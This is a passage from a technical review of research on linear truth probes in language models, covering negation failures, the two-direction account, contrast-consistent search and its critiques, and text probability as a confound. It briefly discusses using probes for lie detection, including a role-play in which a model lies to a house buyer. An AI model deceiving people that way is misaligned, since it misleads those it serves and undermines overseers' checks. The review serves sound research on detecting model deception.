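At the last layer, accuracy fell from 0.826 on the facts to 0.408 on their negations. On the negated company statements, it was 0.555 at the last layer and below 0.5 at the other two layers. For the final column, the training data also included the affirmative versions of the test facts, but accuracy at the last layer rose only to 0.526. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature that matches truth in the training data but not in slightly different sentences.

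An accuracy of 0.373 on negated sentences, like an AUROC below 0.5, means that the probe's scores were inversely related to truth. The word "not" had changed how the probe's feature correlated with the labels. An accuracy of 0.5 would have been less informative, because a probe gets about 0.5 both when its scores are unrelated to the truth of negated sentences and when it classifies every negated sentence as false.

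The reversal was only partial. If the last-layer probe had ignored "not", it would have scored each negated fact like the original. It was right about 82.6% of the originals, so its accuracy on the negations would have been about 17%. The actual accuracy of 40.8% suggests that "not" moved the scores in the right direction, but not far enough.

### Two directions instead of one

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the reversal by splitting truth into two directions. They approximate the activation a of a statement as

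a ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μ is the average activation over the statement's dataset. The truth value τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and the polarity p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true in both kinds of sentence. The polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, points from false to true in affirmative sentences and from true to false in negated ones.

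The product τ·p is 1 if the sentence would be true without any "not", and −1 otherwise. "Paris is not in France" is false and negated, so its product is (−1) × (−1) = 1, the same as for "Paris is in France". So the feature behind t_P could be the truth of the sentence before negation, or the close association between Paris and France. It could also be the probability of the wording, which tends to be lower for true negated sentences than for false ones.

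Suppose that t_G has length 1 and t_P has length 2, and that they lie on separate axes. After subtracting μ, the four kinds of statement have these positions:

| Statement | τ | p | Position | Score along (1, 2) | Score along (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | 1 | 1 | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Vietnam. | −1 | 1 | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Vietnam. | 1 | −1 | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
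| Paris is not in France. | −1 | −1 | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

A mass-mean probe trained on the two affirmative statements points along (1, 2). It gives the true negated statement a score of 1 × 1 + 2 × (−2) = −3, so it classifies that statement as false, and it classifies the false negated statement as true.

Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences cancels t_P, just as association cancelled in the earlier example. The affirmative direction (1, 2) and the negated one (1, −2) average to (1, 0), which gives all four scores the right sign. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with each fact written in all four forms. The sum of the affirmative and negated directions gives t_G, and their difference gives t_P.

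The inversion also disappears if the two lengths are swapped. With t_G of length 2 and t_P of length 1, the affirmative probe points along (2, 1), a true negated statement lies at (2, −1), and its score is 4 − 1 = 3. The probe now reads it as "true" without having seen a single negation in training. In general, the affirmative probe gives a true negated statement the score

(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

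whatever the angle between the two directions. The probe inverts if t_P is longer, performs at chance if the lengths are equal, and works if t_G is longer.

The formula also suggests why adding negated examples helped Levinstein and Herrmann so little. They added 550 negated company statements to about 16,000 affirmative ones, so about 3% of the training data was negated. In the example with lengths 1 and 2, that mixture changes the probe's direction from (1, 2) to about (1, 1.87), and a true negated statement still scores −2.7. Negated sentences would have to make up more than 37.5% of the data for true ones to score above zero. This is only a rough guide, because their classifier was a neural network rather than a mass-mean probe.

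### Evidence for the two directions

Bürger and colleagues used statements on six topics, including cities, chemical symbols and inventors, each in an affirmative and a negated version. They recorded activations at layer 12 of the chat version of LLaMA3-8B, where true and false statements were furthest apart, and chose the t_G and t_P that made the formula best fit the activations. They then tested both directions on a topic left out of the fitting. Accuracy with t_G was high for both affirmative and negated statements. Accuracy with t_P was high for affirmative statements but close to zero for negated ones, as the formula implies.

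In a second analysis, which did not assume the formula, Bürger and colleagues averaged the activations for true and false statements separately in each dataset and looked for the directions along which these averages varied most. The first two directions accounted for more than 60% of the variation and were close to t_G and t_P (cosine similarities of 0.87 and 0.93). Adding sentences with "and" or "or" did not produce a third direction of similar importance. The same structure appeared in Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B and the raw version of LLaMA3-8B. However, after the researchers removed both directions from the activations, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, so some features tied to a single topic remained.

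They also built a classifier that measures an activation's position along t_G and corrects for polarity and sentence length. On unseen topics it was 93.9% accurate, compared with 94.5% for ordinary logistic regression trained on the same balanced mixture. Balanced training data was therefore enough for simple sentences, and the new method added nothing. On sentences with "and" or "or", which neither classifier had seen in training, the new method reached 75% and logistic regression 70%.

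Lie detection is a harder test, and negation matters there because many lies are denials. In one of Bürger and colleagues' role-play scenarios, an estate agent knows that a house has termites and tells the buyer there are no problems with bugs. A probe that inverts on negated sentences would classify this lie as true. Across 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful replies, the new classifier was 95% accurate and logistic regression 79%. Both had trained on negated sentences, so that alone can't explain the difference. However, the comparison used only these 104 replies, which one of the researchers had sorted by hand.

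### From early to middle layers

All of these LLaMA3-8B results come from layer 12. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, repeated the experiment at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a closely related model with 32 layers. At each layer they trained a probe on affirmative statements about cities and tested it on the negated versions.

The probes were trained only on affirmative statements, and from layer 4 on they were almost perfect on statements of that kind. On negated statements, their AUROC was close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, so they ranked nearly every false statement above nearly every true one. In the middle layers, probes trained the same way ranked negated statements correctly.

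Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the truth-related variation in the activations each direction explained. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% and t_G about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about 33%, and by layer 16 t_G explained more while t_P's share was declining. If these shares are roughly proportional to squared length, t_P was about twice as long as t_G at layer 7, much as in the worked example.

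The formula also fits the results at layer 12. When the two directions have equal lengths, it predicts chance performance instead of inversion, and Bürger and colleagues found that true and false negated statements did not separate along the affirmative direction at that layer. Bao and colleagues used layer 12 or 13 for their 8B models, where affirmative probes beat chance on four of six topics. At a layer where the two lengths are about equal, small differences between topics could determine whether a probe beats chance.

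Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a transitional stage in the model's processing, not a universal property of truth directions. On this view, early layers represent whether Paris matches France, and later layers combine that with the "not". Marks and Tegmark's plots for Llama-2-13B support this, since the directions for cities and negated cities go from opposed to perpendicular to aligned across successive layers. In the formula, the affirmative and negated directions are perpendicular exactly when t_G and t_P have equal length.

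However, this account explains the original failure less well, because Levinstein and Herrmann probed layers 52, 56 and 60 of a 60-layer model, long after the transition should have finished. They read the activation at the last word instead of the full stop, but early trials had shown little difference between the two. The remaining possible causes are the older model, the neural-network classifier and the choice of layers. Bao and colleagues attribute the failure to the model. They tested a neural network alongside three simpler probes and found that in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct all four beat chance on negated statements for all six topics. This shows that a nonlinear classifier need not fail, but they used layer 33, so their comparison changes both the model and the layer.

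### Opposites without the word "not"

The same reversal can occur in sentences without negation. In Llama-2-13B, but not in the 70B model, Marks and Tegmark saw true and false statements separate in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than". A feature such as "the first number is greater" would produce this, because it holds in both "Ninety-one is larger than sixty-two", which is true, and "Ninety-one is smaller than sixty-two", which is false. The formula still applies if p stands for the choice between "larger" and "smaller".

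The opposition was also absent from LLaMA3-8B at layer 12, where Bürger and colleagues found that true and false statements separated along t_G but not along t_P for both "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons. Because the comparisons behaved like neither affirmative nor negated sentences, they preferred to describe activations with t_G and t_P rather than with a separate truth direction for each of those two sentence types. Their classifier, trained on the six topics and their negations, was 98% accurate on "larger than" and 97% on "smaller than". Negation still had a large effect at layer 12, so the timing of the transition evidently depends on the sentence.

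Training a probe on statements together with their opposites keeps it from relying on any feature whose correlation with truth reverses between the two, even if the researcher doesn't know what the feature is. The truth labels are essential, since some CCS probes, which are trained without them, learned to detect the word "not". The probe can still rely on a feature that reverses along with truth, such as whether a statement is commonly believed.

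Probes that transferred better after such training did not always influence the model more. Marks and Tegmark shifted the activations of false Spanish translations along the directions of their mass-mean probes and measured how far Llama-2-13B's answers moved towards those it gave for true ones. Adding negated cities to the cities training data raised the effect from 77% to 85% of the full difference. Adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" ones cut it from 71% to 26%, although the combined probe classified the translations more accurately. Marks and Tegmark had no explanation for this. If the opposites only removed a misleading feature, the influence on the answers should have grown in both cases.

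### Larger models and recent tests

Simple negation now causes little trouble for probes trained on both affirmative and negated statements at a fairly late layer. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) used Bürger's method to train a probe on Qwen3-32B with statements about cities and translations and their negations. At layer 49, the probe perfectly separated true from false within the affirmative statements and within the negated ones. The researchers then applied it to versions of the model they had trained on invented documents about the motives of AI users. Each version's probe scores favoured the claims in its own documents. The researchers checked that this held when they negated the claims, which is a useful precaution for any study that treats a probe score as a belief.

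Training probes only on affirmative statements is still risky, even in large models, given the 37% accuracy on negated cities in Llama-2-70B. Size may also matter less than the stage of training. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared six raw models with their post-trained versions. When the training data covered negation, probes recovered the truth of the statements perfectly or near-perfectly in every model. But in two of the raw models, probes trained only on simple statements ranked false negated statements above true ones. After fine-tuning, the same kind of probe ranked them correctly. Several raw models also answered questions about negated statements poorly, and post-training corrected this, largely through changes in the middle layers. These probes read the last token of the prompt, where the model prepares its answer, so an inverted ranking could reflect a wrong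 answer the model is about to give rather than a separate judgement about the statement.

Failures on negated sentences are therefore no longer good evidence that language models lack a general representation of truth. In the middle layers of several models, a linear probe can find a feature whose relation to truth keeps the same sign when "not" is added, sometimes without training on any negated examples. But an individual probe can still have perfect accuracy on affirmative statements and an AUROC near 0 on negated ones, as happened at layers 4 to 10 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A "false" reading on a negated sentence therefore means little until someone has tested that probe, at that layer, on negated sentences.

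A single "not" may also be too easy a test by now. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) reports how consistently seven models answered 350 questions after various rewordings. Consistency was between 92% and 99% when the rewording negated the question, and between 85% and 98% when it used double negation, with GPT-5.4-mini the lowest. The negated datasets of Levinstein and Herrmann, Marks and Tegmark, and Bürger and colleagues all insert only one "not". A sentence such as "It is not the case that Paris is not in France" would be a stricter test, because it contains two negations but has the same truth value as the plain statement. A probe that had only learned to reverse its reading whenever a sentence contains "not" would misclassify this one.

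## Probes trained without labels

Adding negated sentences to the training data removes one confound, but a probe trained on labels may still learn to predict what the labeller thinks is true, as Christiano and colleagues' human simulator does. Labels will be wrong where people share a misconception and unavailable where nobody can check a claim. Burns and colleagues wanted a method that would still work in those cases, so they relied on the logical fact that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true, and used no labels or answers from the model itself.

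### How contrast-consistent search works

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) starts with contrast pairs. A researcher turns a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two texts, one ending in "Yes" (x⁺) and the other in "No" (x⁻). One of them is true, but the training data doesn't indicate which. For film reviews, both texts contain the same review, but one ends with the label "positive" and the other with "negative". The researcher runs the model on both texts and records the activation at the last token of each.

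The most obvious difference between the two activations comes from the last word, which is "Yes" in one text and "No" in the other. To remove this difference, Burns and colleagues normalised the two groups separately, subtracting the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation and doing the same for "No". The two groups then have the same average, and the remaining difference within a pair should mostly reflect which answer is right.

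As in logistic regression, the probe converts a weighted sum plus a constant into a probability p. Training adjusts the weights and the constant to minimise the sum of two losses, averaged over all pairs:

consistency loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

confidence loss = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities sum to one, and the confidence loss is zero when the smaller of them is zero. Burns and colleagues needed both because a probe could make the consistency loss zero by setting both probabilities to 0.5, or the confidence loss zero by setting both to zero.

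| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A probe could minimize the consistency loss alone by outputting 0.5 for every input, or the confidence loss alone by outputting 0 for every input. The trained probe answers a question by averaging p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), and an average above 0.5 counts as "Yes".

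The first two rows have the same loss although they give opposite answers, so training does not determine which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways on the test set and kept the higher accuracy, so a CCS probe cannot score below 50%. They note that conjunctions could in principle identify the "true" end without labels, since "A and B" is true only when both parts are.

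The probe's outputs also don't measure the model's confidence. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that changing the outputs for a statement and its negation from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.99 and 0.01 can lower the probe's loss, however unsure the model is.

### The results in 2022

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics, reading comprehension and common-sense reasoning. They left one model, T0, out of the averages because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. Across the other five, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, after a correction for favouring one answer, and 83.7% for logistic regression trained with labels. CCS's accuracy varied widely between models. It reached 82.1% on UnifiedQA, a model trained to answer questions, but only 61.7% on GPT-J, the one model in the group with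 the same basic design as today's chat models.

A probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% across the datasets, so CCS was not just learning which label was more common in one dataset. Training sometimes succeeded with a single contrast pair. Burns and colleagues concluded that truth is a prominent feature of the activations and argued that few other features would be consistent under negation in the same way.

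The most interesting result for lie detection came from UnifiedQA. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions before each test question, the accuracy of the model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model seemed to have imitated the wrong answers while still representing the right ones. However, a prefix of correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop, rather than the wrong answers. The prefix had little effect on most of the other models. The result also varied between UnifiedQA's encoder, which reads the question, and its decoder, which writes the answer. CCS accuracy in the decoder fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, a drop similar to that in the model's answers.

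The method also relied on labels to some extent, because Burns and colleagues used them to balance their datasets so that each answer was correct equally often. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* reports that CCS can fail when the training data is unbalanced. This may be because of normalisation. If "Yes" is nearly always the right answer, the "Yes" texts are nearly all true as well as ending in the same word, and subtracting their average removes what both features contribute.

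### Any yes/no feature can reach zero loss

The claim that few features share truth's consistency did not last long. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes/no feature of the questions can satisfy the CCS loss perfectly. Let h be a rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, such as whether the question contains an even number of letters. Define a probe by

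p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h.

Substituting these into the two losses gives

consistency loss = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0

confidence loss = min{h, 1 − h}² = 0,

where the second line holds because one of h and 1 − h is always 0. The probe's answer to the question is ½[h + (1 − (1 − h))] = h. So this probe has the best possible loss, and its answers depend only on the number of letters. For n questions there are 2ⁿ such rules, and the loss is the same for all of them.

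Farquhar and colleagues' second theorem covers probes with imperfect loss. It shows that for any CCS probe and any set of desired answers, another probe gives those answers with exactly the same loss, provided the confidence loss is made symmetric. The new probe replaces p(x⁺) with 1 − p(x⁺) and p(x⁻) with 1 − p(x⁻) wherever the original probe's answer differs from the desired one. This leaves the consistency loss, [p(x⁺) + p(x⁻) − 1]², unchanged because only the sign inside the brackets flips. The original confidence loss can change because it rewards values near 0 but not values near 1. Farquhar and colleagues consider this asymmetry a flaw and instead use the smallest of p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), which the replacement leaves unchanged.

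Neither theorem establishes what training will find. A linear probe can only use features that a weighted sum of the activation's entries can pick out, and the number of letters in a question may not be one of them. Even if it is, training may find truth first because truth is more prominent. Farquhar and colleagues accept both points and conclude that the loss gives no reason to expect the probe to find truth in particular, so any success must come from the data, the model or the training procedure.

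Restricting probes to linear ones also does little to constrain them when there are fewer training texts than entries in an activation, because a linear probe can then usually fit any pattern on those texts. Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, measured the loss on new texts and found that it was sometimes higher than 0.20, the loss of a probe that always answers 0.4. On new texts, the probes often rated "Yes" and "No" as both true or both false, so they lacked the consistency that was supposed to identify truth. Their answers were still mostly right, because when one of the two ratings was badly wrong, the other tended to be more confident.

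### Random words and Alice's opinion

To see what training does in practice, Farquhar and colleagues inserted distracting features into the texts. They worked mainly with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model, and trained each kind of probe from 50 random starting points. They compared CCS with two simpler methods that also use contrast pairs without labels. One takes the direction along which the differences between paired activations vary most (the first principal component), and the other sorts the differences into two clusters.

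In the first experiment, half the film-review prompts, chosen at random, ended with the word "Banana" and the other half with "Shed". All three methods identified the sentiment of the reviews well without these words, but accuracy fell to 50% when they were added. The two simpler methods sorted the reviews by the added word instead, as did many of the CCS probes, some with 100% accuracy. Logistic regression trained with labels still identified sentiment, so the activations still contained that information.

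The result is puzzling at first, because both texts in a contrast pair end in the same random word. A probe that simply detected "Banana" would give both texts the same reading and have a high consistency loss. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, suggest that models also represent combinations of features, such as whether the label "positive" occurs together with "Banana" or "negative" with "Shed":

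| Label in the text | Random word | Combined feature |
|---|---|---|
| positive | Banana | 1 |
| negative | Banana | 0 |
| positive | Shed | 0 |
| negative | Shed | 1 |

The feature is 1 for one text in each pair and 0 for the other, so a probe that follows it has zero loss. This is the probe from the first theorem, with h equal to 1 for "Banana". Normalisation does not remove the feature, because its average is 0.5 for both labels. Whether a text is true is the same kind of combination, since a text is true if its label matches the sentiment of the review. CCS can distinguish the two combinations only by how prominent they are.

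Real datasets rarely contain unrelated inserted words like "banana", so the second experiment used an opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, gave the review, and stated that Alice thought it was positive or negative, chosen at random. It then asked for the reader's own view and ended with the label. All three methods without labels predicted Alice's opinion well and the actual sentiment badly. A version of the T5 model trained to follow instructions was less affected, and Farquhar and colleagues had to state Alice's opinion several times to get a similar result.

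The probes failed to find the sentiment of the review. They may have found a representation of Alice's beliefs instead, but Farquhar and colleagues concede that a simpler feature explains the result equally well, namely whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matches the word at the end of the text. Only the explanation based on Alice's beliefs would support their broader worry that a language model represents the beliefs of many characters and that a search for consistent features could return any of them.

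In the third experiment, the task was to choose the topic of a passage from two options. The prompt included worked examples in which Alice always gave the wrong answer for companies because she disliked capitalism. It did not include her answer to the final question, so probes could not find that answer by matching words. On passages about companies, nearly half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would give, while on other topics they were mostly right. The simpler methods were mostly right even on passages about companies. The effect did not appear in the instruction-trained T5, and Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce it in any of the three models they tried. Although this experiment comes closest to the case that matters, it is therefore weaker evidence than the first two.

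Finally, Farquhar and colleagues varied the prompt on TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions. In Chinchilla, accuracy was higher when the prompt included an instruction to interpret each question literally and avoid common myths, whether or not the prompt also attributed the answers to a "Professor Smith". In the other two models, the differences between prompts were less systematic. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such wording should not affect a method that detects knowledge. But Burns and colleagues had said that their method requires the model to actively evaluate whether the input is true, and an instruction to be careful might cause it to do so.

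### Detecting the word "not"

CCS failed in Levinstein and Herrmann's tests even without an added distraction. The contrast pairs in the 2022 experiments were mostly long prompts that differed in a final label. Levinstein and Herrmann paired a plain sentence with its negation, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat", which is the kind of pair that best illustrates the idea behind CCS. They used the same model, LLaMA 30b, and the same statements as in their test of supervised probes.

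| Layer | CCS loss | Accuracy | Average reading, affirmative | Average reading, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 0.013 | 50.2% | 0.389 | 0.601 |
| 56 | 0.003 | 56.8% | 0.990 | 0.012 |
| 60 (last) | 0.009 | 55.2% | 0.968 | 0.035 |

The losses are far below the 0.20 that a constant answer would get, so CCS met its training objective. Yet accuracy ranged from 50% to 57% over the training runs, and 50% is the lowest possible score. The last two columns show what went wrong at layers 56 and 60. About half of the affirmative sentences and half of the negated ones were true, so a truth probe should have averaged about 0.5 on each type. Instead, these probes gave nearly every affirmative sentence a reading close to 1 and nearly every negated one a reading close to 0. At layer 52, the probe found some other consistent feature that predicted truth no better.

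Normalisation was supposed to prevent this. Subtracting each group's average gives both groups the same average weighted sum in a linear probe, so such a probe could hardly have produced readings of 0.968 and 0.035 on the texts used for normalising. The probes in the table were small neural networks with one layer of 100 artificial neurons, which can also use differences in how the entries of an activation vary together. Levinstein and Herrmann report similar outcomes with a variety of methods, but their figures don't show how a purely linear probe would have done.

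They also argue that consistency could never isolate truth, because other properties obey the laws of probability too. For example, the chance that a sentence is "true and commonly believed" and the chance that it is not must sum to one. This example does not quite work against CCS, which compares a sentence with its negation. If a sentence is true but few people believe it, neither the sentence nor its negation is both true and commonly believed. A probe that tracked this property would give both 0, and the consistency loss would be 1. "Believed by most people" is a more serious rival to truth. People who accept a sentence normally reject its negation, so a probe that tracked this property would have no loss.

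### How much the loss contributes

If the consistency loss does not pick out truth, something else must explain CCS's good results in 2022. One reason is that the task was easier than a comparison with 50% accuracy suggests. Roger tested untrained probes with random weights on datasets where a supervised probe reached at least 90%. On some of these easy datasets, the random probes averaged 75%. The scoring rule raises their accuracy a little, because it treats whichever end of the scale gives the higher accuracy as "true", but they could not average 75% unless true and false texts differed along many directions. Burns replied that CCS was still well ahead, since going from 75% to 95% cuts the errors to a fifth. He doubted that random probes would do as well on most models and datasets, but agreed that future work should include them as a baseline.

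The contrast pairs seem to account for most of the remaining accuracy. In the original experiments, taking the first principal component of the differences between paired activations, with no explicit consistency condition, was 70.1% accurate, against 71.2% for CCS. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods gave the same answers more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would. In Chinchilla, the simpler methods were usually at least as accurate as CCS and varied less from run to run.

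The formula for variance explains why they agree. Let X and Y be the positions of the two texts of a pair along some direction. After normalisation both have an average of zero, and Laurito and colleagues write the variance of their difference, using E for an average over all pairs, as

Var(X − Y) = E(X²) + E(Y²) − 2E(XY).

The first two terms are large when the texts lie far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term is large when X and Y have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. The direction of greatest variance therefore tends to have a low CCS loss, whatever feature it represents.

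Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, trained probes on Llama-2-7b using one of the two CCS losses at a time. They used five datasets where CCS had worked well, with accuracies from 87% to 100%. The confidence loss alone gave accuracies from 81% to 100%, and the consistency loss alone gave 60% to 70%. So the consistency loss, which encodes the logic of negation, contributes less than the confidence loss. The confidence loss rewards large readings, which pulls the probe towards directions in which the activations vary a lot. On film reviews, probes trained with only the confidence loss had a cosine similarity above 0.5 on average with the first principal component.

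Schouten and Bloem also found a distraction that, unlike the random words and Alice's opinions, nobody had added deliberately. It was in COPA, one of the datasets from 2022, which tests common sense by asking which of two events is the more plausible cause or effect of another. CCS averaged only 59% on COPA at the answer token. The most consistent direction separated unpleasant answers, such as dinner guests going hungry, from pleasant ones, such as the guests being gracious. The second most consistent direction predicted the right answer 70% of the time.

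### Whether truth-like features are few

Burns had always expected that finding a model's beliefs with CCS would take more than one step. Roger quotes his hypothesis that a highly capable model would represent only a few truth-like features. One would be whether the input is actually true, and another might be what a person would say. There is little reason for a model to compute what a particular celebrity would think of a sentence unless the prompt calls for it. Researchers could therefore list the candidate features and would need only a little more information to choose between them.

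Farquhar and colleagues disagree. They argue that representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people, as well as superstitions, helps a model predict internet text, and that all of these would be consistent under negation. Neither side's evidence settles how many such features a model represents when the prompt doesn't mention anyone.

To see how many truth-like features CCS could find, Roger trained 20 probes, each at right angles to all the earlier ones. Accuracy declined only slightly. In UnifiedQA, for instance, it fell from 92% for the first probe to 91% for the second. He concluded that there are many truth-like features and that choosing among them could be hard. Burns replied that if true and false texts form two well-separated clusters, many different planes will separate them, so the 20 probes may all be giving the same answers. For his purposes,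 probes that give the same answers would count as one feature. Ying and colleagues later found something similar with supervised probes, where directions with cosines near zero transferred almost perfectly.

In another experiment, Roger removed the single direction that runs from the average false activation to the average true one, and the accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes fell to about 50%. Burns took this as a sign that there is only one feature, but readers of Roger's article showed with synthetic data that the same thing happens when several separate coordinates each predict the label. The result may therefore reflect linear algebra more than language models. The standard datasets Roger used were also not built to separate truth from common opinion or a character's opinion.

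### Cluster normalisation and other repairs

Laurito and colleagues tried to remove distracting features from the activations before training the probe. Their method, cluster normalisation, first averages the two activations in each contrast pair. This should largely cancel whatever differs between the two texts, including which one is true, and keep what they share, such as the word "Banana". A clustering algorithm then groups similar averages, ideally separating the "Banana" pairs from the "Shed" pairs. Finally, the method normalises the two kinds of text separately within each group. In the "Banana" group, all texts labelled "positive" have the value 1 for the combined feature in the earlier table, so subtracting their average removes that feature. It doesn't remove truth, because some of those texts are true and others false.

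They repeated most of the experiments of Farquhar and colleagues on Mistral-7B, with these accuracies:

| Test | CCS | CCS, clustered | First component | First component, clustered | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Alice's stated opinion | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Disputed claims, plain prompt | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
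| Disputed claims, professor prompt | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

Clustering recovered much of the accuracy lost to the random words. When Alice stated her opinion, clustering also helped CCS but barely helped the first component. Her opinion was a smaller problem here even without clustering. Most ordinary CCS probes dropped to chance on sentiment, but only a few tracked her opinion. In other models, her opinion often misled the probes, though less than in Chinchilla.

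Clustering made no difference in the last two rows, which use claims chosen to include common misconceptions. Laurito and colleagues describe distinguishing what a model knows from what a simulated character such as the professor knows as a separate problem, and do not claim to have solved it. However, logistic regression scored 0.81 with either prompt, so the activations contained about as much linearly readable information about the truth with the plain prompt as with the professor. The wording may mainly have changed how prominent that information was. Even a perfect fix of this kind would not address distractions that differ within each pair, as the pleasantness of the answers did in COPA.

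Other repairs to CCS address its instability. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, reports that CCS varies so much between runs, datasets and models that finding a good probe may take many attempts, and proposes an alternative. This builds on the principal-component method and also rewards a probe for giving the same reading to paraphrases. Schouten and Bloem replaced the two losses with a calculation that has an exact solution and so needs no random starting point. They add the two activations of each pair and look for directions along which the sums vary much less than the individual activations. This should be true of any feature that takes opposite values in the two texts. Their method matched CCS where CCS was reliable, and otherwise fell between CCS's best and worst runs.

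The calculation also ranks every direction by how consistent it is, so it can be used to check the data. For Amazon reviews, one direction was far more consistent than the rest. For the datasets on which CCS was unreliable, several directions were similarly consistent, which suggests that the contrast pairs differ in more than one respect. But the feature a direction represents cannot be determined from the ranking. Schouten and Bloem identified the feature in COPA by reading the examples with the most extreme scores, and they needed labels to check that the second direction was the one that predicted the right answer.

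### Tests on newer models

CCS, the original method, remains unreliable on newer models. In Llama-2-7b, Schouten and Bloem found that it scored 99% or more at the answer token on Marks and Tegmark's simple statements about cities, translations and number comparisons, but averaged 54% on RTE, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another.

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes 100 runs of CCS on Google's Gemma 3 27B. In 70 of them, the probe classified at least 90% of general factual questions correctly when the prompt contained nothing else. After a long conversation, many of those probes did worse than chance, even on general questions unrelated to it. The study's supervised probes also shifted with the conversation, but mainly on questions related to its subject. Roger had noticed a similar weakness in GPT-J.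 Adding a phrase such as "That's right!" to the end of a text could sharply reduce the accuracy of CCS at the last layer but did not affect logistic regression. Probes eight layers earlier were less sensitive.

Researchers who want correct answers without labels now have better options than CCS. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, including Burns, presents an algorithm that rivals training on human labels. On TruthfulQA, the algorithm reached 91% and CCS 63%. On checking solutions to school mathematics problems, the figures were 77% and 67%, and on judging which replies are more helpful, they were 68% and 53%. The comparison favored CCS by using its best layer and whichever end of its scale scored higher, a choice that alone guarantees at least 50%.

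## Probable text and the model's coming answer

Language models are trained to predict text. Two things that help them do this, the probability of the text so far and the answer the model is about to give, could be mistaken for truth. A probe that reads text probability would classify a statement as true because its wording is unsurprising, while one that reads the coming answer would only indicate what the model is about to write.

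Representing both the probability of the text so far and its own coming answer helps a model predict the next word. An unexpected word suggests that a text is careless, fictional or joking, which changes what is likely to follow. The model computes its next word from the last layer's activations, so the coming answer has to be in the activations by then.

The probability of a text and the answer the model is about to give also both correlate with truth on ordinary data. People write that Paris is in France far more often than that it is in Vietnam, so the true statement is also more probable. Von Klinski and colleagues point out that chat training strengthens this correlation by making honest answers more likely. If a model answers most questions correctly, the answer it is about to give is usually true.

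### How probable the text is

Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between whether a statement is true and the log probability that Llama-2-70B assigns to it. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, 0 is no relation, and −1 is a perfect reversal.

| Dataset | Correlation between truth and log probability |
|---|---|
| Cities | 0.85 |
| Negated cities | −0.63 |
| Spanish translations | 0.95 |
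| Negated translations | −0.89 |

The sign changes because a model is most likely to continue "The city of Paris is not in" with "France", which makes the statement false. A probe that tracked only text probability would therefore get most negated translations wrong. But the mass-mean probes trained on cities and negated cities classified nearly all of these translations correctly in the two larger Llama-2 models. Text probability could still explain the results of probes trained only on affirmative statements, such as the 70B model's probe that failed on negated cities.

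Marks and Tegmark also ran the reverse test, training probes on text probability itself. Their "likely" dataset contains 10,000 texts that an earlier model, LLaMA-13B, generated without a prompt. The last token of each text is either the most probable one according to LLaMA-13B or the 100th most probable. One text, a beginner's programming question, ends with "I have installed python 3.7 together", where "together" is the improbable token. The texts state no facts, so the labels don't depend on truth.

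Probes trained on this dataset were accurate on the Spanish translations, where probability and truth nearly coincide. On datasets where the two are opposed, they did worse than chance, so they had learned something that carried over to factual statements but was not truth. (Shifting activations along the "likely" direction still had a surprisingly large effect on the model's answers.)

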